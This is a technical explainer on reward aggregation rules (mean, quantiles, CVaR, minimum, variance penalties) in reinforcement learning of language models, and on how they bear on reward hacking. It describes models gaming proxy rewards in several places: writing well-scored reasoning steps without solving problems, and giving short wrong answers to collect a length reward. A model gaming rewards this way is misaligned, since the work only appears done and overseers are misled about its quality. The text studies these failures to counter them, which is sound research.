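# Pessimistic and Distributional Reward Aggregation versus Mean Reward in Policy-Gradient Training of Language Models

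## Rewards, policy gradients and the four things that get averaged

Reward aggregation combines several scores of a language model's answer into the single number that reinforcement learning needs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Scores for the same answer often differ. Five scoring models may give it five different scores, and a language model used as a grader may give it 7 out of 10 on one run and 4 on the next. The usual choice is to take the mean. The alternative, pessimism, uses an estimate below the mean, and further below it the more uncertain the score is. This is meant to reduce the effect of a few scores that are too high by relying mainly on the low ones.

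The aggregation rule is the function that summarises the scores. It can be the mean, the minimum, or something in between, such as a lower quantile (the 20% quantile, for example, is the value below which a fifth of the scores lie) or a penalty for disagreement. Researchers apply words like "risk-averse" and "worst-case" to summaries of quite different things. Because training uses these summaries in different ways, an experiment on one may tell us little about another.

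### How a score becomes an update

In reinforcement learning the model under training is the policy. For a prompt x it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y, and a reward r(x, y) grades the response. The aim is to find model parameters θ that make the expected reward as high as possible. The space of responses is far too large to search, so training climbs instead: it estimates the direction in which expected reward rises, takes a small step that way, and samples new responses. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, write this direction, the policy gradient, as

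g(θ) = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where E averages over the training prompts and over the responses that the current policy samples. The factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make this particular response more probable. The reward only multiplies it. So the recipe in words is: sample a response, push the parameters towards producing it again, push harder the higher its reward, and average the pushes. The algorithm knows nothing else about how good the response was. If the score is one point too high, the push is too strong by one point's worth.

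The oldest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, does this with sampled responses. Its gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. If every reward for a prompt lies between 7 and 9, every sampled response gets a strong push upwards, even the poor ones, and only the small differences between the pushes show which responses are better. To reduce the noise, we subtract a baseline from each reward, a number that depends on the prompt but is the same for all its responses. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because equal pushes on everything the policy might produce cancel out, and a good baseline removes much of the noise. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

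A sensible baseline is the average reward that the policy currently earns on that prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long a standard algorithm for language models, trains a second neural network to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and gives response i the advantage

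A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token of the response then receives this same advantage. Suppose two of eight responses to a maths problem are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct responses get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, the formula divides zero by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantages to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the prompt's rewards contribute nothing to the update.

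The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than PPO, because GRPO computes the advantage entirely by comparing a response with the others in its group. DeepSeek sampled 64 per question. Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects of its own, and some variants, such as Dr. GRPO, omit it. Comparing a response with a mean that includes its own reward also introduces a small bias. Gong and colleagues note that, in the version without the division, this bias shrinks the expected gradient to (G−1)/G of its true size for a group of G responses, which hardly matters when G is 64. They leave the response's own reward out of the mean.

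### The tether to the reference model

Most training of this kind also penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The objective becomes the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model. The KL divergence measures how differently the two models distribute probability over responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

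The penalised objective has a known optimum, in which the policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(r/β). *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from this result. With β at 0.1, a response whose score is one point too high becomes about 22,000 times more likely, relative to any other response, than it would be with the right score. Real training may not reach this optimum, but the formula shows that a small overestimate can move the policy a long way, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on β.

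PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, token by token. GRPO puts it in the loss function instead, so that the group comparison uses the plain rewards. DeepSeek used a β of 0.04 with GRPO. In both places, the penalty keeps the policy close to the initial model, because people build reward models from the kind of answers that model gives, and the scores are most trustworthy near those answers. Staying close also limits how much the policy can learn. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that recent projects, among them GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped the penalty where a rule computes the reward. They warn that dropping it is risky where a learned model does the scoring.

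### True reward, proxy reward and reward hacking

The developer wants the answers to have a certain quality, called the true reward here. It cannot be observed directly during training, so training uses a proxy reward instead. Ackermann and colleagues distinguish proxies by what produces them.

A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons. People pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and the network learns to score responses so that the probability of one being preferred to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores (the Bradley–Terry model). Training a policy with these scores as its reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

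In reasoning fine-tuning, the proxy is more often a verifier, a program or model that checks whether an answer is correct. For a maths problem, a program may compare the final answer with the known one and return 1 or 0, often with a small bonus for using the required format. For code, it may run unit tests. Where no simple rule works, for instance because the same answer can take many forms, developers prompt a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade the answer.

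A verifier is in some ways safer than a learned score, but it covers only part of what matters. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), points out that a check on final answers does not assess how the model reached them. A valid derivation and a fabricated one earn the same reward if they end on the same number.

Reward hacking happens when training raises the proxy reward while the true reward stagnates or falls. For example, Ackermann and colleagues trained a very small model (half a billion parameters) on grade-school maths, with a somewhat larger model as the judge. Although the judge was given the correct answers, it could still make mistakes, such as giving a high mark to a wrong answer in a particular format. In their run, the true reward eventually collapsed.

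Reward hacking may still have no settled formal definition. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that almost no proxy qualifies, because if the policy may be any rule that picks responses with some probability, one of the two rewards has to be constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this definition is too strict to be useful and adds two conditions for hacking. The proxy must have tracked the true reward to begin with, since training on the exact opposite of what the developer wanted wouldn't be called hacking. The true reward must also fall below some threshold, because merely falling short of the optimum shouldn't count. The older result is still useful for aggregation, since if practically every proxy can be hacked in principle,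 a cautious rule can at best make hacking harder or delay it.

### Four averages

In the simplest case, different models, or repeated runs of one model, score the same response. Hahami and colleagues treat these scores as draws from a probability distribution and ask which single number should represent it in training. The draws can come from an ensemble, which is a set of separately trained reward models. They can also come from repeated runs of one judge. At a temperature above zero, the judge's output is partly random, so it defines a distribution of possible scores, and the mean of several runs estimates that distribution's mean. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses eight runs per response. Several different judges can also grade the same response, as in the GRPO experiments in *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), where the plain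 average of the judges did no better than the best single judge.

Scores can also be combined across the steps within one response. A solution to a maths problem may have ten steps, and a process reward model scores each one. In the version of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes for step-level rewards, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that end at or after it. *Stop Summation* (2025) replaces the sum with a minimum. In a training run that used the sum, the model learned to write thinking steps, which scored well, without ever solving the problem.

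The policy's own results are also averaged, since the E in the policy gradient formula is a mean over every response the policy might give. High rewards on most responses can therefore offset an occasional very bad one. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, address rare harmful outputs by replacing this mean with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst share α of the outcomes. With ten sampled responses and α at 0.2, only the two worst count. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) had already applied CVaR with a fixed α. The randomness here comes from sampling the responses. Each response has one score, which the method takes as given.

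The remaining average runs over criteria such as correctness, format, safety or length. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) point out in *RVPO* that under the mean, a high score on one criterion can make up for failure on another. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model equally for correct answers and for answers of fewer than 200 tokens, and asked for the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21. A model trained on correctness alone worked out the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. The model trained on the sum replied "1" in eight tokens, which the two rewards correctly scored as wrong and short.

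A made-up example shows how far these cases differ. The scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.65 and a minimum of 0.1, whatever is being scored.

| What the four numbers are | What the mean (0.65) measures | What the minimum (0.1) measures | What training on the minimum favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of one answer from four reward models | The ensemble's central estimate of the answer's quality | The least favourable estimate of the same quality | Answers that none of the models scores low |
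| Scores of four steps in one answer | The typical quality of a step | The weakest step | Answers without a bad step |
| Scores of four answers that the policy sampled for one prompt | How well the policy does on average | The policy's worst result | A policy whose failures are milder |
| Marks of one answer on four criteria | Overall merit, with trade-offs allowed | The worst criterion | Answers without a glaring gap |

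Taking the minimum over the ensemble discards three scores for the same answer, whereas taking it over the policy's own results discards three different answers, including the best one, so the model learns nothing from its best answer.

If every score equalled the true quality of what it describes, the four reward models would agree, the minimum would equal the mean, and pessimism would have no effect, as one would want from a precaution against error. Nothing would change in the other three rows. The bad step would still be bad, the policy would still fail one time in four, and the answer would still lack whatever it scored 0.1 on. Choosing a minimum over steps, results or criteria is therefore a judgement about what matters, for example that an argument is only as good as its weakest step, or that a rare disaster outweighs many small gains. That judgement may be a good one, and these minimums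 may even prevent some reward hacking, as the minimum over steps seems to have done. But they do so by changing the goal, and they offer no particular protection against an answer that the scorer overrates on every step and every criterion. Of the four, only the minimum over several scores of the same response directly addresses doubt about whether the score is right.

Caution about steps or criteria can work against caution about errors. A low mark on one criterion may come from a fault in the answer or an error in the marking, and a rule that gives more weight to the lowest marks gives more weight to both. Montero and colleagues list this among their method's limitations.

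This confusion is especially easy in reasoning fine-tuning. A program that compares final answers gives the same answer the same score every time, so aggregating repeated scores cannot add any caution, even if the program is wrong. When a paper on training with an exact verifier calls its method risk-averse, the caution therefore usually has to be about something else, such as the policy's own results.

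These categories can overlap in practice. When Liu and Harrington's group combined several judges with a method more selective than averaging, the trained model inherited complementary strengths from different judges. This suggests that the judges were partly grading different things, so their disagreement may partly reflect different criteria.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even for a single response, scores can differ without any of them being wrong. Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the thing being measured. If half of all readers prefer a blunt answer and half a gentle one, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because the disagreement would remain even if a reward model predicted it perfectly. If a reward model was trained on only three chemistry answers, its score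 for a fourth is a guess, and the uncertainty is epistemic.

Pessimism can defend against reward hacking only if the variance it penalises tracks real epistemic uncertainty, and Hahami and colleagues make their whole scheme conditional on this. Otherwise the penalty lowers the reward for answers on which people legitimately differ, and misses answers that the reward model scores wrongly but with low variance.

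So it matters where the scores come from. An ordinary reward model outputs one number, which indicates neither kind of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of methods, classifies the alternatives. Ensembles show epistemic uncertainty, because members trained on the same limited data tend to disagree where the data doesn't settle the answer. Bayesian methods also show it, by computing how far a single model's parameters could vary and still fit the data. A model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response captures aleatoric uncertainty, since it learns how much the labels scatter. A model that predicts quantiles of the labels should also capture it, at least roughly. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction for models that grade steps. A single model's predicted probability that a step is correct gives the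 aleatoric part, and disagreement within an ensemble gives the epistemic part. In its experiments, the two were complementary.

Repeated runs of one judge fit this scheme badly. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a judge compared two models' answers prompt by prompt, and 21.2% of the outcomes changed on a rerun with nothing else changed. (The study used one benchmark, one judge family and a pair of models chosen because they were nearly equal, so other settings may well be less noisy.) Averaging reduces this noise, since the variance of the mean of K independent verdicts falls as 1/K, but it doesn't change the bias (*LLM-as-a-Verifier*, 2026). In that paper's experiment, accuracy rose from 74.7% with one verdict to 77.5% with sixteen, and the gains leveled off because the errors on harder examples were correlated.

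Running the judge more times gives a more precise estimate of its average score but doesn't make that average more accurate. If a certain format reliably leads the judge to overrate an answer, all sixteen runs will return the same high score, and the lowest will equal the mean. A low quantile of repeated scores can therefore catch only answers on which the judge's scores vary. Whether scores vary more on overrated answers has to be tested empirically.

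*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a standard survey, stresses that the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is not absolute and that a change of context can turn one into the other. In the example of the blunt and the gentle answer, there would be much less spread if the reward model had information identifying the reader. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects to the phrase "which more data could reduce". It argues that some ignorance remains however much data is added from the same source, and can be reduced only with data from a different source.

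Reward models seem vulnerable to this. Developers typically collect comparisons between answers from the initial model, and another hundred thousand of these may reveal little about the odd answers the policy starts producing late in training. An ensemble won't necessarily flag errors on those answers either, because its members usually learned from the same comparisons and may all extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

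## Why averaging invites reward hacking and a lower estimate can resist it

The mean of several scores is the same whether the scorers agree or not. An answer that five reward models all put near 0.7 gets about the same reward as one they place anywhere between 0.4 and 0.95. The case for treating the two differently rests on four premises:

1. Optimisation favours responses whose scores are too high.
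2. Reward samples disagree more about those responses than about others.
3. The cautious rule lowers their scores by enough to change what training reinforces.
4. The gain from this is larger than the loss on good responses that happen to be uncertain.

The first premise follows almost entirely from arithmetic. The others depend on the scorers, the aggregation rule and the task, and the argument fails if any of them is false.

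### The highest score is usually too high

Suppose N responses to a prompt are equally good, and the scorer gives each one its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On average, the scorer does not overrate any response, but the response with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error.

For two responses the size of the overestimate is easy to work out. The larger of two errors equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average has mean zero. The difference between the errors is normal with standard deviation √2·σ, so the mean distance is 2σ/√π, and half of that is about 0.56σ. For larger N, the expected maximum is

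E[max error] = σ · ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. This has no simple closed form, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a comparison of numerical methods, gives accurate approximations. The top score is too high by about 1.03σ with 4 responses, 1.77σ with 16 and 3.24σ with 1,000. Growth is slow, because the maximum can't exceed σ·√(2 ln N) on average, but it never stops.

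Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) credits to Smith and Winkler (2006). It also affects ordinary experiments. If a company tests several treatments, adopts the one with the best measured result and uses that result as its forecast, the forecast will tend to be too high (*Valuing Winners*, 2026).

An overestimate of this kind is not yet reward hacking, because real responses differ in quality and part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true values vary as much as the errors do, half of the lead is genuine. With 16 responses, on average, the winner is then 1.25σ better than a typical response and its score is 1.25σ too high. Both the true improvement and the overestimate grow with more responses.

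For the true reward to fall, there must be another factor, such as larger scoring errors on bad responses. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are familiar and equally good, and the scorer's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 100 are odd and one point worse, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring familiar response then scores about 0.3 above its true value, while the best-scoring odd one scores about 2.5 above its own, so an odd response gets the highest score almost every time. With only ten responses, one of them odd, the odd one gets the highest score about one time in eight, so optimising harder by choosing from more responses makes the chosen response worse on average.

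This can happen even when errors are not random. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated on its data, and the analyst uses separate data for fitting and evaluation. The option the model rates highest still has a true outcome of zero, although its predicted outcome is comparable to the best possible. This happens because the model is accurate on typical options, and the highest-rated option is not typical. High accuracy on a test set of ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will stay accurate under optimisation.

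### What the mean already fixes

Averaging already protects against independent errors. The mean of five independent scorers has an error of σ/√5, or 0.45σ, so each overestimate above shrinks to 0.45 times its size. With 16 responses, the overestimate falls from 1.77σ to 0.79σ. With 1,000, it falls from 3.24σ to 1.45σ, which is about the overestimate from a single scorer with eight responses.

Pessimism can help only when some responses to a prompt are more uncertain than others. If all are equally uncertain, it subtracts the same amount from every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged, as *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) notes. In GRPO, the group's mean also falls by that amount, so the advantages don't change either. Pessimism therefore gives no protection on a hard prompt where every response is equally uncertain.

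A cautious rule such as taking the minimum can make the ranking of responses noisier than averaging does when the errors are independent and equally large. The minimum of five scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.67σ, compared with 0.45σ for the mean. The minimum is also lower on average, but by the same amount for every response, so this shift doesn't affect the ranking.

The result changes when uncertainty differs between responses, as it does with the 100 odd responses above. If five independent scorers grade all 1,000 responses and we rank by the mean, an odd response still ranks first about 40% of the time. If we have only one scorer but know how large its errors tend to be, we can subtract two standard deviations from each score, and an odd response then ranks first less than 10% of the time. If we average five scores and then subtract two standard deviations of the averaged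 error, an odd response very rarely ranks first. Averaging reduces the errors, the penalty lowers the scores of responses whose errors tend to be large, and a lower estimate based on several scorers can do both.

The penalty must be large enough to change which answer ranks higher. Suppose five reward models score an ordinary answer 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, and an odd one 0.40, 0.60, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The odd answer has the higher mean, 0.74 against 0.70. Its standard deviation is about 0.23, against 0.02 for the ordinary answer, so subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation reverses the order only if the multiple exceeds about 0.18. With a smaller multiple, the odd answer's lead shrinks but it still gets the higher reward. Using the minimum score also reverses the order, with 0.40 for the odd answer and 0.68 for the ordinary one.

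### Lower confidence bounds

Ranking options by a cautious estimate has a well-developed theory in offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns only from a fixed set of past data. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates the problem with ranking by averages, using a choice between actions that appear unequally often in the data. If each reward contains noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average over n trials of an action has a standard error of 1/√n. An action with one trial therefore has a standard error ten times as large as an action with a hundred. The greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest average, may well choose the one with a single lucky trial.

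Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. Each estimate is unbiased, so an action chosen independently of the data would have an expected error of zero. But the greedy rule uses the same data to estimate the rewards and to choose the action, so its choice is correlated with the errors.

Their remedy needs a margin Γ(a) for each action, wide enough that, with high probability, no estimate is wrong by more than its margin. The algorithm subtracts the margin from the estimate, which gives a lower confidence bound, and takes the action whose bound is highest. In the one-step case the proof fits on one line:

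true value of chosen ≥ bound of chosen ≥ bound of best ≥ true value of best − 2Γ(best)

The first step holds because no true value lies below its lower bound. The second holds because the algorithm chose the action with the highest lower bound. The third holds because the best action's estimate is at most Γ below its true value, and its lower bound is another Γ below that estimate. So the loss is at most twice the uncertainty about the best action, no matter how many other actions are poorly understood.

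For the greedy rule, the same reasoning gives a loss of at most Γ(best) + Γ(chosen). The second term can be large because the chosen action may be the one with the widest margin. Using the pessimistic rule replaces Γ(chosen) with Γ(best) in this bound. Jin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for decisions with many steps, where the margins add up along the path that the optimal policy would take. Their algorithm subtracts the bonus that ordinary reinforcement learning adds to encourage exploration.

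In RLHF, the fixed data is the set of human comparisons used to train the reward model, and the actions are responses. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, apply the idea directly. They assume the reward is a linear function of known features, compute a confidence interval for each response's reward, and select the response with the highest lower limit. The expected shortfall from the best choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

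The guarantee comes from the margins, and it carries over less well to neural reward models because nobody can count how often the training data covers a particular proof or essay. Disagreement within an ensemble has to substitute for that count, but it may not bound the error, and it misses errors that all members share.

### A test on best-of-N selection

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) estimates uncertainty without an ensemble. It uses best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model selects one. The method adapts curiosity, a technique that rewards a learning agent for visiting situations it cannot yet predict, but uses the same signal as a penalty.

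The method trains a small predictor network to reproduce the features that the reward model computes for an answer in its first ten layers. The predictor trains on unlabelled answers that the language model wrote to questions from the training part of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. It should do well on typical answers and badly on unusual ones, so its squared error serves as the uncertainty. The selection score is the reward minus λ times this error, with both on a common scale. The error measures how unfamiliar an answer looks, rather than how much reward samples disagree.

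The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and N ran from 1 to 512. The main reward model was small and was trained on OpenAssistant conversations. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues tested on GSM8K and, without retraining the predictor, on two harder benchmarks, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in percent.

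| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

With the reward model alone, choosing among more candidates eventually made the selected answer worse on all three tasks, and almost always wrong on BIG-Bench Hard. The combined score reduced the decline on every task. On GSM8K, its accuracy at N = 512 was 9.6 percentage points higher than the reward model's. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is a relative figure that compares the combined score's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. According to the text, the combined score's accuracy rises steadily with N, but the table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak.

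More surprisingly, the penalty alone beat the combination on both harder tasks. On those tasks, the best strategy was to ignore the reward model and choose the most typical-looking answer. This supports the idea that the reward model's high scores had become misleading, but it is odd evidence for pessimism, because lowering an estimate of quality is only useful if the original estimate contains some information.

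Part of the effect also comes from formatting. The GSM8K prompt required the final number to follow a row of hash signs, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty filters out answers without this format. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long answer to a laundry problem first out of 1,000. The answer halved the wrong person's amount of laundry, which gave 50 instead of 100, and it also lacked the hash signs and final number. The combined score ranked it 996th. It is hard to tell how much of that drop was due to the mistake and how much to the formatting.

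The strength of the penalty mattered in a separate series on GSM8K, where λ ranged from 0 (the reward model alone) to 1 (the penalty alone). At N = 512, accuracy was 71.2% with no penalty, 72.5% at λ = 0.2, 76.0% at 0.4 and 81.0% at 0.8. A mild penalty did little, which fits the point that a penalty must first overcome the overrated answers' lead in score.

The choice of features also mattered. When the predictor had to reproduce the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, no setting got above 74.9% at N = 512. Predictors that fitted their target more closely tended to do worse at selection. Yu and colleagues suggest that these predictors also learned to reproduce unusual answers well, so their error no longer identified those answers as unusual. The prediction error is therefore a useful signal of novelty, but not a calibrated margin like the one in the theory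 of lower confidence bounds.

The paper also includes a theorem about a much simpler setting. Each response is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the true reward is a linear function that depends on only a few directions. The reward model matches the true reward exactly in those directions but may add an arbitrary linear error in all the others. The predictor trains only on responses within the directions where the two rewards match, and λ is large enough to outweigh the error.

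Under these assumptions, plain best-of-N achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible result. If the error in the reward varies as much as the true reward, that fraction is 1/√2, or about 71%. The gap between cautious selection and the best response stays bounded as N grows, while the best response improves roughly as √(2 ln N). The fraction that cautious selection achieves therefore approaches 100%, and its lead over plain best-of-N grows at least in proportion to √(ln N).

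In this simple setting, plain selection also keeps improving as N grows, so the theorem doesn't explain the declines in the table. The theorem also assumes that the unfamiliar directions don't affect true quality, so an answer can never be better because it is unusual. This rules out much of the harm that caution could do.

Best-of-N selection tests an aggregation rule more cleanly than training does. Every rule chooses among answers from the same unchanged model, so differences in accuracy come from how the rules rank those answers. Selection has no learning rate or KL penalty to tune, and N, the number of answers sampled, directly controls the optimisation pressure.

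But a good selection rule may still fail in training, and only experiments that update the policy can show whether it does. Best-of-512 can make an answer at most 512 times as likely as it was under the original model, whereas training with a weak KL penalty can go far beyond that. A policy in training could also learn to write answers that exploit the reward model but that the predictor rates as typical. The predictor also learns what is typical from the original model's answers, so it may flag every departure from them, including the improvements that training is supposed to bring.

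### The correct but unusual solution

A geometry problem may have a standard solution by coordinates and a short one by symmetry that few people find. If the reward models were trained on hundreds of coordinate solutions and no symmetry solutions, their scores for the symmetry solution will probably differ from one another, and a cautious rule will lower its reward. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes this as a tradeoff in which pessimism produces fewer overestimates but more underestimates.

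Accepting more underestimates to avoid overestimates is often worthwhile, because overestimates are more dangerous under optimisation. Overestimating any one of a thousand bad answers can put that answer on top, while an underestimate does harm only if it affects the best answer and no other answer is nearly as good. On a problem the model usually solves, there are plenty of correct answers, so underestimating the unusual ones does little harm. On a problem it solves once in 500 attempts, the only correct answer may be an unusual one, and the model would have learned the most from it.

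When answers are either correct or incorrect, rejecting an uncertain answer in favour of a familiar one helps only if the familiar one is more likely to be correct. Among top-scoring answers, this should be true more often as optimisation gets stronger, because more of the uncertain ones will have scored highly by error. The results on GSM8K hint at this, since selection by the penalty alone was slightly too conservative at small N. But Yu and colleagues don't report how many correct answers their penalty rejected, so their net gains don't show how much harm those rejections did.

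Theory doesn't settle the matter in favour of pessimism either. Jin and colleagues prove that their algorithm is minimax optimal in a linear setting, up to factors that depend on the size of the problem, which means roughly that no other method has a much better worst-case guarantee. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) shows that for a simple choice between actions, greedy and even optimistic rules are nearly minimax optimal too, so minimax optimality is not enough reason to prefer one of them. Pessimism differs in that its guarantee depends on Γ(best), as the one-line proof shows. The guarantee is strong when the scorers are reliable on the best answer. For the symmetry solution, Γ(best) is large, so the guarantee is very weak.

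A mean can be the right choice when the aim is good performance on average rather than in bad cases. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that choosing the action with the highest posterior mean (the expected reward given both the data and prior knowledge) does at least as well on average as any other rule, including pessimism.

However, the posterior mean is not the plain average of the scores. In the earlier example, the ordinary answer had a mean score of 0.70 and the odd one 0.74. If answers to this prompt have a typical quality of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the five reward models err independently, the best estimate is still about 0.70 for the ordinary answer but only about 0.62 for the odd one, because scattered scores are weaker evidence that an answer is so far above the norm. This reverses the order without any deliberate pessimism.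 Part of what a cautious rule achieves may therefore be a correction that the posterior mean would make anyway. But when scores are low and scattered, the posterior mean moves the estimate up towards 0.5, while a cautious rule moves it further down.

Wrongly rejecting a solution during training also makes it harder to recover. If the lower estimate turns the solution's advantage from positive to negative, the update makes the policy less likely to sample it. The solution may then never appear in a later group, even if a scorer would now mark it correct.

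## The aggregation rules from mean to minimum

Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt. The first is an honest answer of middling quality, with scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The second is a bad answer in a style that four of the five models overrate. Those four give it 0.95, and the fifth gives it 0.1, which is about right. A good aggregation rule should give the honest answer the higher reward. The table applies the common rules to both responses, where r is a score, K is the number of scores and V is their variance.

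| Rule | Formula | Honest | Exploiting | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | sum of the scores / K | 0.620 | 0.780 | Exploiting |
| Median | middle score | 0.600 | 0.950 | Exploiting |
| 40% quantile | second lowest of five | 0.600 | 0.950 | Exploiting |
| 20% quantile | lowest of five | 0.600 | 0.100 | Honest |
| CVaR, α = 40% | mean of the two lowest | 0.600 | 0.525 | Honest |
| Minimum (worst-case rule) | lowest score | 0.600 | 0.100 | Honest |
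| Variance-penalised, λ = 1 | mean − λ·V | 0.618 | 0.664 | Exploiting |
| Variance-penalised, λ = 2 | mean − λ·V | 0.617 | 0.549 | Honest |
| Mean minus standard deviation | mean − √V | 0.580 | 0.440 | Honest |
| Entropic, β = 0.5 | −β · log(mean of exp(−r/β)) | 0.618 | 0.630 | Exploiting |
| Entropic, β = 0.25 | −β · log(mean of exp(−r/β)) | 0.617 | 0.471 | Honest |

Every cautious family in the table except the minimum has an adjustable setting. For the quantile, the variance penalty and the entropic rule, the table shows one setting that works and one that fails. So we learn little from the statement "we used a pessimistic reward" unless we also know the setting and how the scores are distributed.

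### Mean and median

The mean gives every scorer the same weight and relies on independent errors to cancel, but the four errors in the example all go in the same direction. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that even one faulty scorer is a problem. If four models are accurate and a fifth overrates some trick, the policy's reward still rises by 0.2 for every point the trick adds to that model's score.

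The median instead assumes that most of the scorers are right. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) includes it among its aggregation rules as a robust estimate of the true reward. The median ignores a single outlier, which is useful when the outlier is too high. In this example, the outlier comes from the only model that judged the answer correctly, so the exploiting answer's lead grows from 0.16 to 0.35. The median isn't pessimistic, since more disagreement does not by itself lower it.

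### Quantiles and the minimum

To find the lower quantile at level q, we sort the K scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position q·K, rounded up. With five scores, the 20% quantile is the lowest score and the 40% quantile is the second lowest. In the example, moving from the 20% to the 40% quantile raises the exploiting answer's reward from 0.1 to 0.95.

A quantile at position m ignores the m − 1 scores below it, however low they are, so it can catch an overrated answer only if at least m scorers give that answer a low score. If each of five scorers independently has a 20% chance of doing so, the lowest score is low in 67% of cases, but the second lowest is low in only 26%.

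Using more scorers doesn't necessarily help. With twenty, the 10% quantile (again the second-lowest score) is low in 93% of cases, but the 40% quantile (now the eighth-lowest) is low in only 3%. Adding scorers makes the quantile more reliable if the level q is below the share of scorers that would mark the answer down. Otherwise, it makes the quantile almost certain to miss the fault. Nobody knows this share in advance, and it probably differs from one kind of fault to another.

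This is an argument for a very low quantile level, and the minimum is the lowest of all. Coste and Anwar's group state that the minimum requires at least one scorer in the ensemble not to overestimate the true reward. The minimum then can't overestimate it either. It also has no setting to tune. But the condition covers only overestimates, and a single scorer that underestimates a good response can give it a low minimum. If each scorer mistakenly marks down a good answer 5% of the time, independently of the others, the minimum of five is wrong about 23% of good answers and the second-lowest score about only 2%. With twenty scorers, the minimum would wrongly mark down 64% of them. Adding equally good scorers therefore makes the minimum harsher, whereas a quantile at a fixed level stabilizes.

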